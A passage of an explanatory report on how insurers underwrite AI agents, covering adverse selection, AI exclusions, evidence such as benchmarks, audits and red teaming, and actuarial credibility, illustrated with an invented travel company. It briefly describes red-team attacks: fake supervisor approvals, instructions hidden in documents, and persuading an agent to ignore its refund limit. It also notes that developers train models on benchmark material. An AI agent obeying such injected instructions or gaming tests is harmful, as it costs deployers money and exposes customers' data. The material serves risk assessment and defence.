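# How Insurers Assess Claims About the Safety of AI Systems, and Why the Assessor's Independence Matters

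## How insurance for AI losses works and why insurers need proof

Insurance for AI losses pays when an AI system costs its owner money, or when it harms someone else who then claims compensation. The insurer has to judge how often the system will fail and what a failure will cost, but it usually did not build the system, often cannot inspect it, and gets much of its information from the applicant. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers responded to an earlier unfamiliar technology, electrical equipment, by founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study its fire hazards and certify products.

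An imaginary travel company wants insurance for its AI customer-service agent, which answers questions, changes bookings and grants refunds. An AI agent is a system, built on a large language model, that accepts instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight. The company's agent runs on a foundation model, which is a general-purpose AI model that many other products also use. The company rents this model from its developer. The travel company is the deployer, the firm that puts the system to use. It states in its insurance application that it tested the agent and that the agent passed.

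AI failures of the kind insurers fear do happen. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. The airline lost 812 Canadian dollars, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The travel company takes its application to a broker, a firm such as Marsh or Aon that finds cover for the buyer. The broker may approach a carrier, the insurance company whose capital pays the claims, or a managing general agent, which selects and prices risks for a carrier while the carrier bears most or all of the loss. Armilla, a managing general agent that specializes in AI cover, is backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital, two syndicates at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for specialist insurance. A carrier often buys protection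 from a reinsurer, which bears part of the carrier's losses in return for a premium. Deciding whether to insure an applicant, at what price and on what terms, is called underwriting.

The managing general agent may be the only party in this chain that looks at the travel company's test results, but the carrier and the reinsurer pay if those results were misleading.

### How a premium pools risk

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss. (The figures in this example are invented.) The expected loss is 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000 a year, but the travel company cannot budget for that because in any given year it will lose either nothing or $500,000. An insurer that covers 1,000 such companies can budget for its losses because the yearly total is more predictable. It expects 20 losses a year, costing $10 million in all, and in about 19 years out of 20 the count will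 fall between 11 and 29. It charges each company $10,000, plus an amount for expenses, profit and the capital it must hold against bad years. With 10,000 companies, it expects about 200 losses, give or take 28, so the count varies even less relative to its size.

This assumes that one company's loss does not make another's more likely. If the 1,000 agents shared a defect that made them all fail at once, claims would still average $10 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in 98 years out of 100, and $500 million in each of the other two.

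### Good and bad applicants at the same price

Real applicants differ in their risk. Suppose half of the 1,000 companies are careful, with a 1% yearly chance of loss, and half are careless, with a 3% chance. The average is still 2%, so an insurer that cannot tell the two groups apart charges the same $10,000, ignoring its own costs. Suppose also that any company will pay up to one and a half times its expected loss for coverage.

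| | 500 careful companies | 500 careless companies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss, each | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Most each will pay | $7,500 | $22,500 |
| Buys at $10,000? | No | Yes |

Once the careful companies leave, the carrier collects $5 million from the careless ones and expects to pay them $7.5 million. It has to charge $15,000 to break even, and at that price it loses the careful companies for good, although each would have paid $7,500 for cover that costs the carrier $5,000. This is adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest applicants to buy the most cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones.

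The example assumes that similar-looking AI systems differ considerably in risk and that their owners know it. There is decent evidence for the first assumption. Trout and colleagues describe two voice agents that give financial advice and look alike on paper, but only one has output filters and human oversight. They also cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from comparable models made by different companies and got very different results, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed.

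Evidence for the second assumption is weaker. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) summarises a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, of 600 corporate insurance buyers. Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered a serious failure, showed more interest in cover. This is consistent with adverse selection, but also with the simpler explanation that heavier users have more to insure. The survey also measured stated interest, not purchases.

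Cover can also change the buyer's behaviour. Suppose the travel company pays $4,000 a year for staff to review large refunds, which cuts the chance of a loss from 3% to 1%. If the company is uninsured, the review saves it $10,000 a year in expected losses, more than the review costs. If a policy pays every loss at a fixed premium, the review saves the company nothing, and if the company stops doing it, the carrier's expected claims triple. Economists call this tendency to take less care once losses are insured moral hazard. A deductible, the part of each loss that the buyer keeps, restores some of the incentive. Here it would have to reach $200,000 before the review paid for itself (2% of $200,000 is $4,000), which is 40% of a $500,000 policy. The carrier could instead make the review a condition of cover, but it would then need a way to check that the review takes place.

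### The market at the end of 2026

Until recently, most businesses had cover for AI losses by default. A commercial general liability policy, which covers a business when it injures someone, damages property or, for example, defames a competitor, did not mention AI and so did not exclude it. Coverage lawyers call this silent cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that standard policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced.

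Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. The figure is best treated as rough, because exposure that carriers do not record is hard to count and the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells explicit AI cover. Silent cover also causes problems for buyers. *Old policies for new technology*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that a business may rely on cover that the insurer later disputes, or fail to claim on cover it had.

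In the United States the default is changing. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording on which most general liability carriers build. Since January 2026 carriers have been able to attach its optional generative AI exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out three of them:

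- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big I, an association of insurance agents. The travel company's agent clearly fits this definition.

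The words "arising out of" also make the exclusion broad. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job and could find a later claim on that job excluded. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when the AI came through a vendor. Some carriers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS reads this as letting a plaintiff's mere allegation of AI use defeat the cover.

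ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI. Their scope will depend on definitions, because a chatbot that only gives information may not count as an autonomous agent. That distinction is expected to end in litigation, according to Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The travel company's agent talks to customers and also moves their money.

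State-licensed insurers generally file new policy wording with the state's insurance regulator. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by large insurers to exclude AI from coverage. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had approved the most. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 exclusion records by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Rosanes reports that every state but Minnesota had at least one.

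These numbers show what carriers may do, not how many businesses have lost cover. The records are kept state by state, so one carrier's form probably appears many times. CSIS counts a little over 60 insurers behind the 2026 filings. AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. In July the Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

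Trade reports since then suggest that insurers are using AI exclusions more. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) described brokers urging clients in October to check their policies, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability insurance in November. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

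Affirmative cover, which a policy states explicitly, is growing from a small base. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The buyer and the insurer agree on an accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the system performs worse than that. Armilla covers underperformance, false output and regulatory violations, with limits of up to $25 million per policyholder. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Testudo, which began selling in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI. In June, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines.

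Across standalone policies, PYMNTS reported in May 2026 that limits ranged from $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars. The largest developers need far more coverage. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The market's total size is harder to establish. The consultancy Deloitte has forecast $4.7 billion in global premiums by 2032, and Trout and colleagues are still asking regulators to collect basic figures on policies and premiums.

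The sellers differ most in how much information they want. Munich Re has experts examine the system and uses its error rate to help set the price. Testudo's co-founder George Lewin-Smith told S&P Global in February 2026 that it can quote within an hour from "high-level factors" such as the model provider and the business use. Before its launch, Testudo also promised buyers that it would not require lengthy audits. It avoids insuring companies that build or customise AI products, so the travel company could buy its policy only if it had left the vendor's agent largely unchanged. A quick quote takes little effort from either side, but it does little to distinguish a careful travel company from a careless one.

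### Generative AI against Berliner's criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a type of risk. The Geneva Association (2025) applied them to generative AI, grading each criterion as a minimal challenge, some challenge or a violation of insurability under traditional models. The violations are all among the five actuarial criteria, and Jia and colleagues name the three that stand out: maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry. (CSIS lists loss frequency in place of average loss in one passage, and the correct three in another.)

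| Criterion | What an insurable risk requires | The finding for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses strike by chance, at a rate someone can identify | Hard to judge where nobody has validated the system |
| **Maximum possible loss** | The worst case is within the insurer's means | One failure can disrupt many firms and industries |
| **Average loss** | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and misinformation can make it very high |
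| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate, across many similar risks | Little history and dissimilar uses, though enough losses should come in the medium term |
| **Information asymmetry** | The buyer does not know much more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to verify safeguards, and owners may alter systems after deployment |
| Premiums | The price covers the cost and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms |
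| Coverage limits | Buyers find the limits high enough | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with social values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legality | The law permits cover and is reasonably settled | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

The Geneva Association calls its grading "inherently subjective" and offers it as a basis for discussion. It also finds that older, narrower AI, which predicts or classifies within set bounds, meets the criteria fairly well. So the grades describe a technology with a short record, and some should improve as insurers collect more data on losses.

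The verdict on average loss looks sound, although the case for it is easy to overstate. CSIS cites losses from Air Canada's $812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion and attributes all of them to systems that confidently generate false content. But Anthropic's settlement was about copyright, and another of the examples, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a deepfake fraud. A fairer comparison is between what Air Canada paid for a false statement by its chatbot and the $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries. The Google figure is only a claim, but it is more than 100,000 times as large.

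Information asymmetry is the failure that proof can repair. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, writing in the Geneva Association's report, notes that an insurer can often judge a company's cyber risk from public data, whereas a company's use of AI is mostly internal. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and concluded that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data", since underwriters collected little information about how their clients used AI. CSIS argues that every other failure becomes easier to repair once insurers can verify what applicants tell them. That is plausible for frequency and average loss, because an insurer that knows what it insured can learn from its claims. It is much less plausible for the maximum loss, because a fault in a model shared by 1,000 agents can affect all of them even if each agent has a good report.

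### Verification claims and two kinds of independence

A verification claim is a statement about an AI system or its owner's practices that someone presents as having been checked. Test scores, audit opinions, certificates and the line on the travel company's application are all verification claims. The assessor is whoever did the checking, which may be an auditor, a test laboratory, a certifier or the insurer. On this application, the assessor is the travel company itself.

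The earlier example shows what such a claim is worth. If carriers could see which companies were careful, a careless one would pay $15,000 and a careful one $5,000. A careful company therefore has good reason to prove its quality, and a careless company stands to save $10,000 a year by appearing to do the same. Suppose that every careful company passes some test and that a fraction f of the careless ones pass too. This fraction is the test's false-pass rate. With equal numbers of each to begin with, the average expected loss among the companies that pass is

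(5,000 + 15,000f) / (1 + f) dollars.

At f = 0.2, the premium is about $6,700, so the careful companies, which will pay up to $7,500, buy cover. At f = 1/3, the premium is exactly $7,500. If f is any higher, the careful companies drop out again, and the market is the same as it was without a test. The test does not have to be perfect, but the carrier needs a rough estimate of f, which depends partly on who ran the test and what that assessor stood to gain from a pass.

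This is why there is interest in assessor independence, which means the assessor's freedom from the assessed party's money, choice, control and influence. It differs from statistical independence, which the pooling of 1,000 companies relied on. Two losses, or two test results, are statistically independent when one does not make the other more likely. Either kind of independence can exist without the other. A laboratory with no ties to any developer might test 1,000 agents honestly, but if they all run on the same model, the carrier could still face 1,000 claims in the same week. If 1,000 companies instead graded their own agents, and those agents had no component in common, the claims would arrive one at a time, as the pooling arithmetic requires, but there could be far more of them than the premium allowed for.

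## What underwriters ask for and what each kind of evidence shows

The travel company's broker sends the underwriter a proposal form (a questionnaire the applicant fills in and signs) and any test reports and certificates the company has. Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to write a standard form for AI, but for now carriers use their own.

Even the published forms for technology companies contain few questions about AI. Philadelphia Insurance (2025) asks what percentage of revenue comes from "Artificial Intelligence Software/Services", in a list that also includes circuit-board manufacturing. Admiral asks for a similar figure. It also asks whether the applicant uses a chatbot, as part of a question about users' consent, and includes a yes-or-no question about whether the applicant tests all its software before deployment. At-Bay's *Tech E&O Insurance Short Application* (2026), a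 form for professional liability cover, lists 17 named products for remote access and 13 for device security, but mentions AI only once, in a tick-box for companies whose technology deals in AI-generated content.

Underwriters can ask for more than the form requires. Jeff Kulikowski of the insurer Westfield Specialty says in Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* that he used to ask whether and how a client used AI. Now he also asks which models the client uses, how it chose them and how it checks their output. Trout and colleagues propose a longer list of questions. The table applies some of them to the travel company, with invented answers.

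| What the underwriter asks | The travel company's answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent do, and for whom? | It answers the public's questions, changes bookings and grants refunds | Its mistakes reach people who can sue |
| Does it recommend actions or take them? | It pays refunds of up to $500 without approval | One mistake is cheap, but 1,000 of them cost $500,000 |
| What can it access? | Booking records and the payment system | It can leak personal data as well as lose money |
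| Who oversees it? | Two employees approve larger refunds | The check works only if they have time to read the cases |
| Which model does it use? | A rented foundation model, which the developer updates | Its behaviour can change when the travel company has changed nothing |
| What controls and logs exist? | A filter on replies, and transcripts kept for 30 days | A customer may complain after the transcript has gone |

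Some answers matter more in combination. Trout and colleagues cite a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three risky permissions: to process untrusted input, to read private data, and to communicate externally or make important internal changes. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to look up another customer's itinerary and send it out. The travel company's agent has all three and could hardly do its job without them, so the underwriter needs to know what other safeguards reduce the risk, such as whether the agent can open only the logged-in customer's bookings.

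The answer about oversight also needs a follow-up question. If each of the two employees approves 400 refunds in an eight-hour day, they have an average of 72 seconds for each one. The broker Lockton has warned that human safeguards become less effective when agents transact on their own (Snape, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, 2026). Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often reviewers override the system. The override rate is useful but ambiguous, because a rate of 1% could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that the reviewers approve nearly everything.

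### How much underwriters know about their clients' AI

The Lloyd's Market Association survey suggests that few of these answers were reaching underwriters in 2025. The association sent members 31 questions, which they could answer for any of 65 imagined AI losses. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Members could respond on several losses, so fewer than 144 people may have taken part. The association analysed only the four losses that drew the most responses, between six and 19 each. Many respondents found the questions hard, partly because they had so little data that they could not always tell whether a client used AI at all.

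The respondents were still fairly confident. Across all the losses, 71% of responses rated it very or somewhat likely that clients tested their AI in representative conditions, and only 18% called clients' safety procedures inadequate. The loss closest to the travel company's involves AI that gives a client wrong advice or service. For this loss, a third of respondents did not know whether adequate testing was taking place, yet 89% rated risk management as adequate. So at least a fifth rated risk management as adequate without knowing whether the testing was, although in a group this small that is about four people.

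Trout and colleagues see "a significant disconnect" between the Lloyd's survey and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The two are only loosely comparable, because the Lloyd's survey covered almost any software that works from a statistical model, and procedures can be adequate without being mature. The Lloyd's survey is better evidence of what underwriters did not know than of how well their clients were managing AI. David Powell, the association's head of technical underwriting, also called it an "opinion survey" when the association published the results in January 2026, in *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*.

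### The kinds of evidence

Freddie Scarratt of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re told a panel that The Royal Gazette covered that insurers can either work from lawsuits and past losses or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". In practice, an underwriter may have several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's answers | The company's own staff | What the signer believes about the system |
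| Public benchmark | Researchers write it, and developers or testing firms run it | A model's score on fixed tasks |
| Performance evaluation | The deployer, its vendor or an outside laboratory | How often one system fails at its intended work |
| Red teaming | Security staff or hired specialists | What a deliberate attacker can make the system do |
| Fault injection | Engineers, usually on a test copy | How the system responds when part of it breaks |
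| Organizational audit | Internal or outside auditors | Whether the company follows its stated procedures |
| Certificate | A certification body | Whether a system or company met a standard |
| Telemetry | The deployer's or vendor's logging software | What the system did in real use |

The applicant's answers are easy to collect, and they cover things that testing the system can't show, such as who has the authority to switch it off. But Trout and colleagues say that applicants often answer incorrectly, either through misunderstanding or on purpose. A form also describes the company only on the day someone filled it in. Yes-or-no questions are also easy to satisfy. A company that tried 20 conversations one afternoon and a company that ran 10,000 can both truthfully tell Admiral that they test their software.

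At-Bay has an executive declare that the answers are true to the best of the signer's knowledge "after reasonable inquiry". An executive who doesn't know about the marketing department's chatbot could honestly sign that. Admiral also asks a better question on its form, which is what would most likely happen if the applicant's product failed. Answering it requires the applicant to think about failure, and an underwriter can learn something even from a vague reply.

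### Gallagher Re's case against benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which different models can be compared. Trout and colleagues call benchmarks "blunt instruments" that are good for sorting applicants and following trends, and less good for pricing a particular deployment. Gallagher Re went further in June 2026, arguing that benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss". Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) sets out its reasons:

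- A model can score well and still invent facts, decide inconsistently or misread instructions.
- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
- Training towards a narrow set of tests can make models behave alike, so that an insurer's clients are more exposed to the same faults.
- Benchmarks do not measure whether many clients could suffer the same failure at once.
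- The range of inputs that a deployed system may meet is practically infinite, and fixed safeguards cannot cover it.

Many leading models also score so close to the maximum that their scores do little to distinguish one applicant from another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. Neither test covers refunds.

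The objections about training on the test and about scores near the ceiling are strong. The one about infinite inputs is weaker, because it applies to every test, including those that Gallagher Re prefers. No test can guarantee that a system will never fail, but if the test cases resemble real ones, a test can estimate how often the system fails, just as pollsters estimate the views of millions of people from a sample.

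Gallagher Re wants evaluators to measure four things instead, according to Global Reinsurance: how often models hallucinate, how consistent their decisions are, how they fail, and whether failures could coincide across deployments. For the travel company, an invented refund rule would be a hallucination. A tester could measure consistency by submitting the same refund request in 20 different wordings and counting how often the decision changed. How the agent fails matters because wrongly refusing a refund and wrongly paying one lead to different claims. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, adds that the broker wants testers to use real-world inputs, attack the system, and retest models as developers update them.

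Some public tests measure failure. Gallagher Re points to the Omniscience Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which takes into account whether a model guesses when it lacks the answer. But such a score is not a loss rate, because an AI agent that looks up a refund policy before replying may rarely need to guess.

Tests can also be expensive relative to the premium. Running another of the firm's tests, the Intelligence Index, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, about half the travel company's $10,000 premium in the earlier example. Everyone who uses the model can share that result, but a test of the travel company's own agent would have to be paid for out of that one premium.

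### Restricted models and whole systems

Gallagher Re is also concerned about what happens when developers keep their most capable models from the people insurers rely on to evaluate them. Ed Pocock, its head of cyber security, describes the release of Anthropic's Mythos model to a vetted group of partners as a new category, restricted distribution. In his summary of the broker's report, which Rosanes quotes, he writes that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced". Insurers would then charge extra for uncertainty, or treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety.

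An outside evaluation may not measure the risk an underwriter needs to assess. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well Mythos could carry out cyberattacks and published the results. An insurer can't use those results to estimate how often the model would misquote a refund policy.

Pocock's claim is too strong for a deployer like the travel company. Its agent consists of a model plus written instructions, a link to the booking system, a reply filter, a $500 limit and two human reviewers. A mistake by the model causes a loss only if the other parts fail to stop it. An assessor can test this system through the travel company's account, even if the developer would never let that assessor test the model separately. The system may perform better or worse than the model's record suggests. It could do worse, for example, if a good model is connected to an outdated refund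 policy and so consistently gives wrong answers.

The argument is stronger in other cases. An insurer that covers the developer needs to know how the model behaves in all its uses. Tests of one deployer's system cannot show whether the same fault affects other deployers, and they go out of date when the developer changes the model. Dangerous cyber capabilities are a separate problem, because an attack can harm people who do not use the model. Better testing of the travel company's agent would not reduce that risk. Gallagher Re cites data in which the average time before attackers exploited a disclosed software flaw fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

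### Tests of the deployed system

A performance evaluation measures how a system behaves under the conditions in which it will be used. For the travel company, the tester might collect typical customer requests, run them through the agent and have people grade each reply and action. The sample should also include long conversations, since Trout and colleagues note that performance can drift over many exchanges.

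An evaluation comes closer than the other kinds of evidence to giving an insurer the failure rate it wants, but even a very large test can mislead if it has the wrong mix of cases. Suppose the agent mishandles 0.1% of routine requests and 5% of disputed refunds, and that disputed refunds make up 10% of real conversations. It will then make 590 errors in every 100,000 conversations. If disputed refunds make up only 2% of the test, the test results would suggest only 198. The underwriter would see about a third of the true error rate, even though nobody had falsified anything.

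A company that wants a good result can adjust the agent until it passes a known set of cases, run several evaluations and submit the best, or have the tester examine a more cautious version than the one customers use. An underwriter can guard against some of this by asking who chose the cases, how many evaluations the company ran, and which version the tester examined.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. A red team might tell the travel company's agent that a supervisor has approved a refund, or hide instructions in a document that the agent will read. Trout and colleagues advise testers to persist, because a system that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth attempt.

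The number of successful attacks in red teaming is not a failure rate, because the attackers choose inputs that ordinary customers would seldom send. If the team extracts $20,000 in refunds, the worst possible loss is at least $20,000, but a better team might have extracted more. Red teaming therefore sets a minimum for the worst loss, although Trout and colleagues consider it well suited to finding the upper bound of severity. The system's permissions give a firmer upper bound, for example if the payment software stops all refunds once they reach $50,000 in a day. A company can weaken red teaming by giving the team only two days, by disconnecting the refund tool for safety, or by blocking only the exact phrases that worked.

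In fault injection, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing, engineers break part of the system on purpose and watch what happens to the rest. Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered the practice for their own services. The travel company's engineers could make the payment system pay a refund but fail to confirm it, and see whether the agent pays again. Where several agents work together, engineers could corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others act on it. A good result covers only the faults somebody thought to try. It may also be weak evidence about the live system if the test copy has different connections or less traffic.

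### Audits, certificates and telemetry

An organizational audit examines a company's procedures. The best-known example among technology firms is SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's controls over matters such as security. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type II report covers how they worked over a period. Admiral asks applicants whether and when they completed either type, and what they changed as a result. An underwriter can learn more from the changes than from the date.

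An auditor can establish that the travel company tests each new version of its agent without judging whether the tests are any good. The audit's scope also matters, because a company can obtain a clean report on systems that do not include the agent. The documents may also be biased in the company's favour. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* advises corporate buyers to treat governance documentation as "a defence asset". This is sensible for a company that may have to defend itself in court, but it also gives the company a reason to write such documents with a judge in mind.

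A certificate records a pass in an audit, sometimes with technical tests, against a published standard such as AIUC-1. It saves the underwriter time but leaves out most of the audit's detail. Trout and colleagues compare two certified agents, one that trades for a brokerage and one that summarises documents inside a law firm. The model and safeguards might be the same, but the potential losses are very different. They also note that certification produces much more data than the pass, so an underwriter should ask for the full report. A company can still choose an easy standard, or keep displaying a certificate after it has changed the agent.

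A certifier may also be hard to hold responsible. One of Chubb's loss scenarios involves an outside firm that certifies a model that later causes harm. Chubb expects the claim to fall first on the certifier's professional liability insurance, and it expects disputes over contractual limits and whether third parties could rely on the certificate. An underwriter who intends to rely on a certificate should therefore check whether its terms allow that.

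Telemetry, the data that software records automatically about a system's use, avoids the problem of unrealistic test cases because the cases are real. If the travel company's agent has run for a year, its logs can show how many refunds it paid and how often staff reversed them. For an agent that has not launched there is nothing to show, and even a long record may contain no rare disaster. Logs also miss errors that nobody noticed. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the transcript looks like any other. The company can choose a quiet month to present, or define "incident" so narrowly that it has none. (Monitoring after the policy begins can reduce that problem, and a later section covers it.)

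### What access allows an assessor to conclude

Trout and colleagues point out that the depth and rigour of any technical test depend on the access the applicant grants. An assessor who receives only documents can conclude that the travel company has a testing procedure, and perhaps that staff follow it. An assessor with access to the public chat window can observe the agent's replies, but if the agent writes that a refund is on its way, the assessor cannot tell whether any money moved.

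Logs of the agent's actions would settle that. They would also show whether the model refused a bad request or the filter caught it, which matters if the company later replaces the filter. With access to the configuration, the assessor can check whether the payment software enforces the $500 limit or the limit appears only in the agent's written instructions, which an attacker might persuade the agent to ignore. The assessor can also confirm that customers use the version that passed the test.

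Only the developer has the model's internal parameters and training data, so the travel company cannot grant access to them. An assessor working for the travel company can therefore report that testing revealed no hidden faults in the agent, but has little basis for saying that the model contains none.

Limited access weakens a good result much more than a bad one. An assessor who obtains an improper refund through the chat window has found a real weakness, however little else they could see. If the assessor fails to obtain one, the agent may be sound, or the assessor may have looked in the wrong place. An assessment report should therefore state what access the assessor had as well as the score.

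Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers offer meaningfully lower premiums to companies that grant deeper access, while acknowledging that such access creates security risks and takes staff time. The incentive makes sense, but a refusal is hard to interpret. A company may refuse because it has been careless and has something to hide, or because it is careful and doesn't want strangers reading its customers' travel plans. A test copy with invented customers would address the privacy concern, but it wouldn't show how the agent treats real customers.

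The travel company's file might contain a signed form, the vendor's benchmark scores and an evaluation the vendor ran through the chat window. The underwriter can then decline, quote a price that allows for the gaps in the evidence, or ask for more, such as a red-team exercise with the refund tool connected. Some insurance firms can do the testing themselves. *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, describes Armilla as a firm that was already evaluating and auditing AI systems when it planned to become a managing general agent. But a $10,000 premium does not pay for much testing, so on small policies the underwriter will often depend on evidence that someone else chose and paid for.

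## How much weight a test result or audit can bear

Suppose the vendor's evaluation in the travel company's file found no failures in 5,000 test conversations. The underwriter has a standard price for agents of this kind and must decide how much the clean result should lower it. Actuaries, who estimate insurers' future losses, have worked on a similar problem since at least 1914, when Albert Mowbray asked how much payroll an insurer had to cover before it could set a dependable price from its records.

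Their name for the weight a body of evidence deserves is credibility. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013), the US profession's standard on the subject, defines credibility as the predictive value that an actuary attaches to a set of data "in a given application". The same test can therefore deserve a high weight as a guide to wrong answers and a low one as a guide to lawsuits. Actuaries usually express the weight as a number Z between 0 and 1, and use it to blend two estimates:

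estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × standard rate

Suppose the standard rate for a company's class is $100,000 a year, but the company's own record suggests $40,000. If that record gets a weight of Z = 0.2, the estimate is 0.2 × $40,000 + 0.8 × $100,000, or $88,000. The company's record is 60% better than its class, but its rate falls by only 12%, because much of a good record may be luck.

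### How many claims make a record reliable

In the classical method, a record has full credibility (Z = 1) when chance is unlikely to have moved it far from the true average. The actuary chooses what "unlikely" and "far" mean, commonly a 90% probability of being within 5% of the true average.

Suppose claims arrive independently and an insurer expects n of them. The actual count will vary around n with a standard deviation of about √n. For large n the counts follow a bell curve, which has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The count therefore has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of n when

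0.05n = 1.645√n, which gives n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

The insurer of 1,000 travel companies in the earlier example expected 20 losses a year, so it would need 54 years to collect 1,082 claims. That figure accounts only for the number of claims, and the insurer needs more if claims vary in size. For example, if the standard deviation of claim size is twice the average, the requirement becomes 1,082 × (1 + 2²), or about 5,400 claims.

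With fewer claims, the actuary gives the record partial weight, chosen so that chance moves the blended estimate no more than it would with a fully credible record. Relative to its size, a count of n claims fluctuates by 1/√n, and a fully credible count by 1/√1,082. Setting Z/√n equal to 1/√1,082 gives the square-root rule:

Z = √(n / 1,082)

One year's 20 claims would have a Z of about 0.14.

The square-root rule ignores the quality of the alternative. If the companies in a class differ greatly, the standard rate is a poor guide to any one of them, and each company's own record deserves more weight. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann took this into account in the 1960s. His method weights each estimate by how precise it is. A company's average over n years has a variance of (yearly variance / n), and the standard rate misses the company's true average by an amount whose variance is the spread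 between companies. Working through the algebra gives

Z = n / (n + K), where K = average variance within a company / variance between companies.

K is also the number of years of data at which a company's own record deserves as much weight as the standard rate. In the earlier example, half the travel companies had a 1% yearly chance of loss and half had 3%. A company with a yearly chance p of loss has a yearly variance of p(1 − p), which averages 0.0195 across the two groups. The true rates lie 0.01 either side of the 2% average, so the variance between companies is 0.0001. K is therefore 0.0195 / 0.0001, or 195 years.

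After one year without a loss, the travel company's Z is 1/196. Its estimated chance of loss falls from 2% to 1.99%, which takes about $51 off a $10,000 premium. Ten clean years would lower the estimate only to 1.9%. Tests are so attractive to insurers of AI because a tester can run thousands of conversations in an afternoon, while the company's loss record grows by only one year at a time. Trout and colleagues recommend using evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data" when setting prices.

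### What a clean test rules out

An agent can pass all 5,000 trials of a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 5,000 passes is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.06%. At any higher rate, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 0.06% the 95% upper bound. An agent with that failure rate would fail about 600 times in a million uses. For any test with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the 95% upper bound.

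The trials are often not independent. The vendor may have written 50 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times. An agent that misunderstands a scenario will probably fail several versions of it, so the later versions add less information than the first. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

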